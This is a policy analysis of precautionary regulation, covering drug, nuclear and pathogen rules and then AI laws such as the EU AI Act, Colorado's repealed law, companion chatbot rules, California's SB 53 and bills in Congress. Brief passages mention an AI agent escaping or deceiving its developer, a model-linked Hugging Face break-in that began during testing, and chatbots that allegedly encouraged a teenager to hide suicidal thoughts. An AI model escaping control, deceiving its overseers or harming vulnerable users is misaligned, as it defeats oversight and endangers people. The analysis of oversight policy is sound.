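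Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Under the previous law, a company had to show that a drug was safe, and the FDA had 180 days to reject it. The amendments removed this time limit and required companies to prove that a drug works, usually through controlled trials. *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* (Danzon and Keuffel, 2014) finds that these rules are largely still in force.

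Thalidomide is weaker evidence for the 1962 law than its reputation suggests, because the FDA had already kept the drug off the market under the older law. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, cites experts who believe that the FDA would probably have approved thalidomide even under the new law. Delay protected Americans, because the evidence from Europe arrived before the FDA decided. A country that waits can learn from harm elsewhere only if the harm doesn't spread, so waiting could help with a faulty AI diagnostic tool but not with a global catastrophe.

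The law's cost has been in dispute since Peltzman (1973) estimated that consumers' net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. He also estimated that the law cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. The law was meant to keep useless drugs off the market, and some of the missing drugs would have been useless. But Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, points out that drugs rated ineffective by the American Medical Association made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before. The number of new drugs also fell by 54 percent relative to Britain, so a worldwide slowdown in research cannot fully explain the drop.

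However, some of the decline may have begun before 1962. The amendments also led to a review of older drugs, which by the early 1970s had removed about 600 ineffective medicines from the market.

Critics also count patients who died waiting for good drugs. Beta blockers, which reduce the risk to people who have had a heart attack, reached Europe in 1967 but the United States only in 1976, according to the economics website Econlib. The FDA feared that long-term use might cause tumours. Critics estimate that these drugs could save 10,000 or more lives a year, which would mean 90,000 deaths over the nine-year delay. That total is probably too high, though even a tenth of it would be a serious harm. Large trials did not establish the benefit after heart attacks until the early 1980s, so doctors in 1967 would not have known to prescribe the drugs so widely.

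People with rare diseases bore a disproportionate share of the burden. Trials are expensive even when a drug will have few buyers, so companies abandoned some drugs, which *Orphans in the Market* calls "orphaned". Congress took 21 years to ease this part of the burden. In 1983 it offered makers of such drugs seven years without similar competitors and a tax credit for half their trial costs. By 1998 the number of drugs for rare diseases was more than five times what it had been in 1979, while the number of other drugs had less than doubled, though some of the new rare-disease drugs would probably have appeared anyway. Congress took 30 years to ease another part of the burden, with a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting review targets. Mulligan cites research that found this law brought large gains for patients with little loss of safety.

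### Nuclear power

Experts disagreed widely about the danger of nuclear power when the United States was tightening its nuclear rules in the 1970s. A 1975 government study estimated the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor runs. With 70 reactors, about as many as the country had in 1979, that means anywhere from one accident every three and a half years to one every 357 years. The estimate also left out human error.

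Critics of precaution often blame safety rules for the nuclear industry's decline, as Weil does in part. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, argue that economic conditions contributed more. By September 1974, utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by at least a year. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. These delays came before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident cannot explain them. But regulators had also begun adding requirements before the accident, so the dates don't show how much of the rising cost came from regulation.

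The greatest harm may have been deaths from the fuel burned in place of nuclear power. Widely used European estimates put coal at about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly from air pollution, and nuclear power at less than 0.1. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. If a coal plant replaces it, about 200 more people die each year. If a gas plant replaces it, at roughly three deaths per terawatt-hour, the figure is closer to 20. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide since 1971.

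Hansen and Tickner classify nuclear power as a case where critics defined the risk too narrowly, because the critics ignored radioactive waste and cost. But Hansen and Tickner also define the risk narrowly, because they leave deaths from coal out of their discussion.

Some of the rules probably prevented a great deal of harm. American reactors had to have containment buildings, and the one at Three Mile Island held in most of the radiation. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable building. The fair criticism is therefore that some requirements added cost without much safety and lasted too long. In 1992 Congress let a single licence cover both construction and operation, but it was still passing laws to speed up licensing in 2019 and 2024.

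### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" research hoped it would help them recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared that a modified virus would escape. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in the work, which was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year.

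In October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause followed a series of accidents at federal laboratories that year, including one in which staff may have been exposed to live anthrax. None of the accidents involved a modified virus, but they showed that even the best-equipped laboratories made mistakes. The pause covered 21 projects at first, and the NIH later exempted 10, some of them because researchers needed the work to develop treatments.

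In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review, and only a handful of projects underwent it in the following years. The Covid-19 pandemic revived the dispute. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a stricter policy.

Nobody knows whether the 2014 pause prevented an outbreak. Any one laboratory is unlikely to start a pandemic in a given year, so three years without such an accident were likely with or without the pause. The harm from delaying experiments is uncertain too, because their benefit was disputed. The pause also did not apply to laboratories abroad or to privately funded ones. Of the four cases, this one most resembles catastrophic AI risk, and its results are the least clear in hindsight.

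### The 2023 letter on AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter also urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading laboratory stopped, and companies did not announce short pauses of their own until 2026.

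Koh and Sanguanmoo judged the letter premature because no significant harm had occurred in the years after it. That record is a fair objection to the letter's demand that developers build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive. This standard is close to the strong precautionary principle, and developers could not have met it in advance for GPT-4's successors.

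But the letter also asked laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. Whether the pause would have been worthwhile therefore depends partly on what they would have achieved in that time, and we can't infer that from the harmless years since 2023. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this in an extension of their model, where society can gain safety as well as information by waiting, because a dangerous technology can become safe in the meantime. They assume that this happens no faster, and perhaps more slowly, once the technology has grown.

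Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI is on a catastrophic path, and that safety work can correct such a path at a rate of 10 percent a year. Six months of that work would lower the chance to about 19 percent. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, that one percentage point is worth about $100 billion. The gain would be smaller if researchers needed stronger models to study the problem, or if laboratories spent the time preparing larger training runs.

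The organisers of the 1974 moratorium also proposed a conference to discuss the risks and a permanent committee to write guidelines. The AI letter had no comparable body to judge whether a six-month pause had been long enough.

### How common false alarms are

Individual cases cannot show how often precaution turns out to be unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They searched the literature, interviewed experts, and found 88 health and environmental scares that somebody had called overregulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected danger did not exist. The 88 cases break down as follows.

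| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 |
| The danger was real | 28 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the danger | 7 |
| Reducing one danger could increase another | 6 |
| Real false alarm | 4 |

The four genuine false alarms concerned the artificial sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, a corn disease and the 1976 swine flu. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They are right that critics exaggerate, since the critics' examples of false alarms included acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, all of which are real problems.

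But the 4 false alarms among 88 cases don't show how often precautionary rules prove needless, because the list contains only cases that critics had complained about, and a few books supplied most of them. In a third of the cases, nobody knows yet whether the danger was real, and the number of false alarms could rise to 36 if all of those proved harmless. The definition of a false alarm also leaves out rules that were much too strict for a real but small danger. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

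The review also does not support its broader claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, because it did not count missed dangers in the same way. The agency chose its case studies with the help of editors and advisers, and most are missed dangers by design. It invited industry to submit examples of false alarms for its first report, in 2001, but received no suitable ones.

The swine flu case shows that a precaution can be reasonable even if the threat never materialises. In early 1976 twelve soldiers at a US army base fell ill with a new flu strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because of a rare nerve disease among recipients, and the pandemic never came. Including lawsuits, the programme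 cost roughly $225 million, while the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. Ignoring inflation and the vaccine's side effects, vaccination was worth its price if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 6 percent and the vaccine would have prevented most of the loss.

One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. This would have preserved most of the option value and spared people the side effects. The head of the responsible agency and a few colleagues thought distribution would take too long and rejected the idea during a break in a meeting. The full committee never properly discussed it.

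### Whether temporary rules ended, and who paid

None of the explicit pauses became permanent, which counts against the fear that any emergency measure will last forever. But each led to further rules, and the flu researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year. A six-month pause on AI would probably also run late and end in regulation. The DNA guidelines are the best example of interim rules that were loosened as knowledge grew, and most of the loosening came after the NIH added a procedure for revising them.

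How fast a rule loosens may also depend on whom it burdens. Biologists knew exactly which experiments the DNA guidelines prevented, and they had the expertise and standing to object. Heart patients who died for lack of a beta blocker did not know that a rule was to blame, and the drug law changed far more slowly. If this pattern holds for AI, developers will push effectively against rules that burden them and could get them loosened before the evidence justifies it. Rules that mainly deprive the public of some future benefit would tend to last too long. But nuclear power doesn't fit the pattern, because utilities knew what the rules cost them and relief still came slowly.

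These cases may be unrepresentative, because people remember thalidomide for its victims and Asilomar for its success. Few historians study modest rules that worked, and they can't study drugs that were never developed.

The historical record also has a gap for extinction, because only survivors can write it. If 100 worlds each ignored a warning about a 10 percent risk of extinction, about 90 would survive, and historians in every one of those could record the warning as a false alarm. They would write the same thing if the risk had been 1 percent or 50 percent. A long list of disasters that never happened is therefore weak evidence that the next warning of extinction is wrong. Lesser disasters leave survivors who can count the victims, so history is a better guide to rules against fraud, faulty medical tools and other short-term harms.

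## Rules in operation: AI laws against short-term harm

AI laws against short-term harm have so far produced few measurable results. The main duties of the EU's AI Act have not started to apply, and Colorado repealed its 2024 law on automated decisions before it took effect. Lawmakers began work on rules on companion chatbots for minors later, after families had sued over their children's deaths, but those rules took effect sooner.

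### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

According to the guide *Key Issues*, the AI Act sorts AI systems into four classes by intended use. It bans uses with unacceptable risks and places detailed duties on high-risk ones. A third class, which includes most chatbots, must meet transparency rules, and the rest are largely free of duties.

A system can be high-risk because of what it does, such as filtering job applicants or deciding university admissions, or because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an independent check, such as a medical device.

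Before a company offers applicant-ranking software in the EU, it must identify risks to safety and fundamental rights, test for them, check its data for bias, write technical documentation and make sure people can oversee the results. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for developing and maintaining the product. It then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical goods. No public authority has to authorise the system first, as Ahern (2025) points out in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*.

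This approach relies heavily on technical standards. The Act requires accuracy and robustness in general terms, and standards turn these requirements into steps engineers can follow. A company that follows an officially recognised standard may presume it complies with the part of the Act the standard covers. Without such a standard, the company has to guess what a regulator will accept.

### Late standards and new dates

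In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the duties for high-risk uses were due to start. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, attributes the slow progress to technical complexity, the need for consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard.

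The first standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, ten weeks after the original start date, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers only quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first in a set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Companies also could not be sure which products counted as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines on that question were still a draft in June 2026.

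The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties six days before the old deadline. It entered into force on 27 July and moves the start to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The preamble cites late standards and the late creation of national authorities as the reasons, and concludes that keeping the old date would have raised costs too much.

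Politics also played a part. Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026) describes growing worry about Europe's competitiveness and reports that industry representatives heavily outnumbered civil society representatives at the Commission's consultation meetings. But the standards were missing, so the official reasons were not just a pretext.

The Commission had proposed that the duties start once standards and guidance were ready, after a delay of at most 16 months. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which give companies more certainty and leave the Commission less discretion. The Commission's proposal would have tied the start date to evidence of readiness, but it would also have rewarded anyone who delayed the standards. With a fixed date, legislators may have to vote for another delay if the standards are late again.

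The postponement will still matter after December 2027, because the Act exempts systems already on the market until their makers significantly change the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the high-risk duties, although discrimination law would still apply to employers who use it.

Nobody knows how much harm the delay allows. If the duties would have prevented 30,000 wrongful rejections of job applicants a year, a 16-month delay would allow 40,000. The delay would not harm any applicants if the duties would only have made companies produce more paperwork.

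### What else the EU amended

The 2026 regulation loosened some duties. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. A feature that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. AI in machinery moves to the EU's separate machinery law, and smaller companies may use simpler documentation.

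The same regulation added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

Legislators added this ban quickly. In January 2026, according to Fudan University, the Commission opened an investigation into X over risks that included manipulated explicit images and its Grok AI feature. The investigation was under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. By the end of March, Parliament and the Council had both backed a ban, and they adopted it in July. The harm was easy to describe, and legislators already had a list of prohibited practices to add to. Having such a list is an advantage of a general law, even one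 whose other parts are behind schedule.

The Act's original bans have been in force since February 2025, and since August 2026 chatbots have had to disclose that they are not human. But no regulator can yet fine a company for breaking the high-risk duties, and researchers cannot yet test whether those duties reduce discrimination or injuries.

### What the sandboxes have delivered

The AI Act required every member state to have a regulatory sandbox running by August 2026. When negotiators agreed in May to extend the deadline by a year, only one of the 27 had one running, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches*, from the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu, counts Denmark's as operational too. Germany ran a pilot that only simulated a sandbox, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* from the Bundesnetzagentur,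 its network regulator.

Spain's sandbox is the only one with substantial results. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that it received 44 applications and accepted 12 high-risk systems. Eleven had completed the programme when it closed in June 2026, according to *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2026). Participants received training on the law, adapted their systems and went through a compliance check. Officials used the experience to write public guides, which other companies can follow until the standards arrive.

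The guides are useful, but Spain's sandbox mainly taught companies how to comply and officials how to check them. Economists expect a sandbox to show whether a product is harmful, as a limited trial does in the models of Gans and of Guerreiro and colleagues. The ministry announced how many systems finished the programme, but gave no count of dangerous faults found or harms avoided.

Other countries may struggle to attract companies. Ahern notes that companies following a recognised standard are presumed to conform to the Act, but participants leaving the trial are not. Participants must also meet the Act's requirements during the trial, and they may worry about confidentiality. They avoid fines if they follow the regulator's guidance in good faith, but must still compensate anyone their tests injure. That liability may deter some companies, though it gives the rest a reason to test carefully.

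Supporters often point to Britain's sandbox for financial technology. Companies that completed it received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and approval took 40 percent less time. But the regulator chose the participants, and promising companies might have raised more money anyway. More investment also does not show that customers were safer.

### Colorado's law that never applied

Colorado's legislature passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It covered "consequential decisions" in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers and the businesses using their systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the businesses would also have had to assess the systems' effects every year.

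Legislators postponed the law's start from February 2026 to 30 June. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the state's attorney general promised, after a federal lawsuit challenged the law, not to enforce it over the summer while a replacement was pending. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI, the developer of Grok, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

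The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that companies must still disclose their use of automated tools and keep records, or face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. It covers tools that process personal data and "materially influence" a decision, which excludes many ordinary business programs that the older wording might have covered.

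The 2024 law would have required employers to look for bias before anyone complained. Under the new law, a rejected job applicant learns that software was involved and can seek human review. This partly solves the problem that victims of a biased algorithm may never find out about the bias. But one applicant cannot see that the software rejects, say, women twice as often as men. Someone has to compare thousands of decisions to detect that, and the new law drops the requirement that employers do so every year.

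Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the retreat to fear of overregulation, citing the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's postponement. The main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, called the original law "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

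Neither law has yet protected Colorado's residents, two and a half years after the first one passed. Companies that prepared for the 2024 duties spent money on requirements that no longer exist. The state gained a more workable definition, but a study committee could have produced that without a statute.

### Companion chatbots and minors

A companion chatbot simulates friendship, romance or emotional support. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had taken his own life, sued the chatbot company Character.AI. The family alleges that a chatbot drew him into a sexual attachment and dismissed his hints about suicide. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family. The Western Journal's opinion column *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI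 Chatbots* describes both suits.

These are allegations, and individual cases can't show how often chatbots cause such harm. OpenAI has estimated that more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This estimate indicates how many distressed people use ChatGPT, but not whether using it makes them better or worse.

Companies changed their products before most of the new rules applied. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, and in November Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits, bad publicity and the prospect of legislation could each have contributed. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had also demanded information from seven companies in September as part of an inquiry.

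New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law also requires operators to regularly remind known minors that they are talking to a machine, and it lets injured people sue. Other states have followed while Congress debates, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026).

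The federal GUARD Act would go further and ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 in April 2026. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have made it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors. Before the vote, the committee softened that provision, limited age checks to companion chatbots and raised the maximum fine to $250,000 per offence.

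The approval did not make it law. The House passed its own package on children's online safety in June, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports. A Senate committee has also advanced four rival bills, and several senators call the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

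### Objections to age checks

To keep minors out, a company has to check adults' ages too. Under the GUARD Act, adults could show a government ID or rely on information they had already given to a bank or app store. They would lose some anonymity in conversations that may be very private, and a leak of identity records would be hard to undo. The bill limits what companies may collect and how long they may keep it, but Senator Alex Padilla, who voted for it, still had concerns about data security.

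Age checks can also misclassify people. If 20 million adults and 2 million minors tried to use companion chatbots, and the check got 2 percent of each group wrong, it would lock out 400,000 adults and admit 40,000 minors. Some of the excluded minors might move to foreign services with fewer safeguards.

Civil liberties groups also object to the bill's wording, which they fear could stop children from using chatbots for homework or customer service, The Record reports. The committee's amendment partly addresses this by limiting the age checks to companion chatbots. But a general assistant can also act as a friend if the user wants one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still finds important definitions unclear, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*. A cautious company might check everyone's age or block minors altogether.

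These objections are much stronger against the ban than against a duty to respond safely to suicidal users. Such a duty needs no identity check, and it protects adults as well.

### Early rules and late rules compared

| Rule | Adopted | Original start | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses | June 2024 | August 2026 | Starts December 2027 |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products | June 2024 | August 2027 | Starts August 2028 |
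| Colorado's 2024 law | May 2024 | February 2026 | Repealed; narrower law starts January 2027 |
| California's companion chatbot law | October 2025 | January 2026 | In force |

Ahern presents the AI Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because the EU legislated before AI became too embedded to control. But the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and its duties for high-risk uses will start more than six and a half years later. By then, many employers and banks will have built their work around the systems the Act covers, so legislating early will have done little to avoid the dilemma.

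Because the laws were drafted early, some definitions also became outdated. The 2021 proposal classified AI by specific uses, so negotiators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT arrived. Legislators were still narrowing the term "safety component" in 2026, and Colorado replaced its central category.

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser worry that interim rules will outlast the evidence for them. In Europe and Colorado, legislators instead weakened or postponed duties before anyone could see how they worked in practice. By contrast, officials loosened the US guidelines on recombinant DNA after several years of experiments. Legislators changed the two AI laws mainly because of missing standards, expected costs and political pressure, none of which shows whether the harms were smaller than they had thought.

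Waiting for observed harm produced faster and more precise rules for chatbots. California's law took effect about 15 months after the Setzer family sued. Society could still correct the products after that delay, but if the allegations are true, they had already contributed to children's deaths.

Even before those deaths, legislators would have been justified in requiring a response to suicidal users. The technology was new, but the danger to a suicidal teenager was familiar, and referring users to a crisis line imposes little burden. A ban on companion chatbots for minors needs more evidence because it would also take the product away from those it helps. Researchers could get some of that evidence by comparing states with different rules, though suicides linked to chatbots may be too rare for them to detect a change. Regularly testing how chatbots respond to simulated users in crisis would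 provide evidence sooner.

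## Rules in operation: AI laws and pauses aimed at catastrophe

Laws against catastrophic AI risk are much weaker than the bills legislators first wrote. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large developers describe how they manage the danger, but none requires official approval before a release. Congress has passed no such law. In 2026, however, the federal government used export controls to cut off two AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted their own work.

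### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million in damage.

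Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected to its strict standards for even the most basic uses of a large model. The second objection is a fair point about false alarms, but the first is a reason to regulate more models, and the law Newsom signed a year later has the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

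SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, changed the duties proposed in the vetoed bill. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and industry experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. SB 53 put these ideas into law. A large developer must write, publish and follow its own safety framework. It must report a critical incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires it to summarize any catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

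SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. It also omits developer liability, which was among SB 1047's most controversial provisions (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as putting transparency first, to build the evidence for later regulation. Interim rules have the same purpose, but SB 53 has no end date.

### New York and Illinois

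New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul thought that version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's.

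*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives a less flattering account, in which New York dropped a requirement for independent audits after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Both accounts may be right, since vague duties are hard to follow and companies have an incentive to say so when they dislike a duty.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of frontier developers. The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily.

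| Law | Main duties | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plan, ability to shut down, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation | Starts January 2027 |
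| Illinois SB 315 | Published framework, incident reports, yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

These fines are small for these companies. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million in under eleven minutes. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computation to train a model could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation.

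### The EU's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

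A company can show compliance by following a code of practice, which most leading developers signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must find their own way to meet them.

European law is stricter than California's in two ways. A developer must reduce the risk, whatever its own framework promises, and the Commission can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger, so a company with revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. But the Commission could not enforce any of this until August 2026, so there is little experience to judge it by.

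CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus among regulators that companies should write and publish safety frameworks. Regulators do not agree on who decides whether a framework is good enough.

### What companies have disclosed

Most of what SB 53 requires was already common practice. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it said the law would formalise what many leading laboratories already did. Anthropic published a compliance framework shortly before the law took effect. For such a company, the extra cost is mostly staff time, and the earlier illustrative figure of $10 million a year per developer for paperwork is probably too high.

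The law's benefit is harder to see, partly because California exempts incident reports from its public records law to protect trade secrets and security. The state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027, so outsiders can't yet count the incidents or tell whether officials did anything about them.

The state laws also define incidents narrowly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that they generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. A developer might therefore not have to report an AI agent that escaped without hurting anyone, unless the agent had deceived the developer in a way that revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. Near misses like this are the best evidence regulators can get before a disaster. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers to report any loss of control.

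The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act alone over long periods, and that it had complied with the law. A court would have to interpret a rule that OpenAI wrote and can change.

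Disclosure still constrains companies a little. SB 53 makes it illegal to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. A company that weakens its framework must also publish its reasons within 30 days, so journalists, employees and investors can object. But a company willing to accept the criticism can lower its standards and stay within the law.

### Who could stop a model

Each of the three main proposals before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim and colleagues explain. Anthropic has circulated a fourth, the draft AEGIS Act, which Politico published in October. The proposals differ mainly in what has to be proved and who has to prove it.

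| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what showing | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Secretary of Commerce | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | At once in an emergency; orders last 45 or 90 days |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by withholding approval | None; the developer needs approval first | Automatically |
| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger, or a serious and immediate danger for emergency orders | Emergency power soon after passage, most other powers after 18 months |
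| AEGIS Act (leaked draft) | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk of catastrophe, proved in court | When the court rules |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office sets out the FRONTIER procedure. An independent evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary judgment, without warning if there is no time to give one. A 90-day order requires a written finding, and each renewal requires a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

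Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), evaluators would judge that a developer has reduced risk enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This form of cost-benefit analysis is sensible in theory, but it requires the probability estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable for policy.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the strong precautionary principle, because developers would need approval before putting a model on the market. Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them even internally. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, which is similar to the limits on pace that Gan modelled. No other bill in Congress attempts this. Sara Jacobs's office, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer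 Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the bill's emergency power as "targeted".

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered that incident. The break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and models not offered to customers.

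The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. US drug law worked in a similar way before 1962. The deadline would limit the harm from a slow regulator, but an overworked agency would let dangerous models through.

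### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

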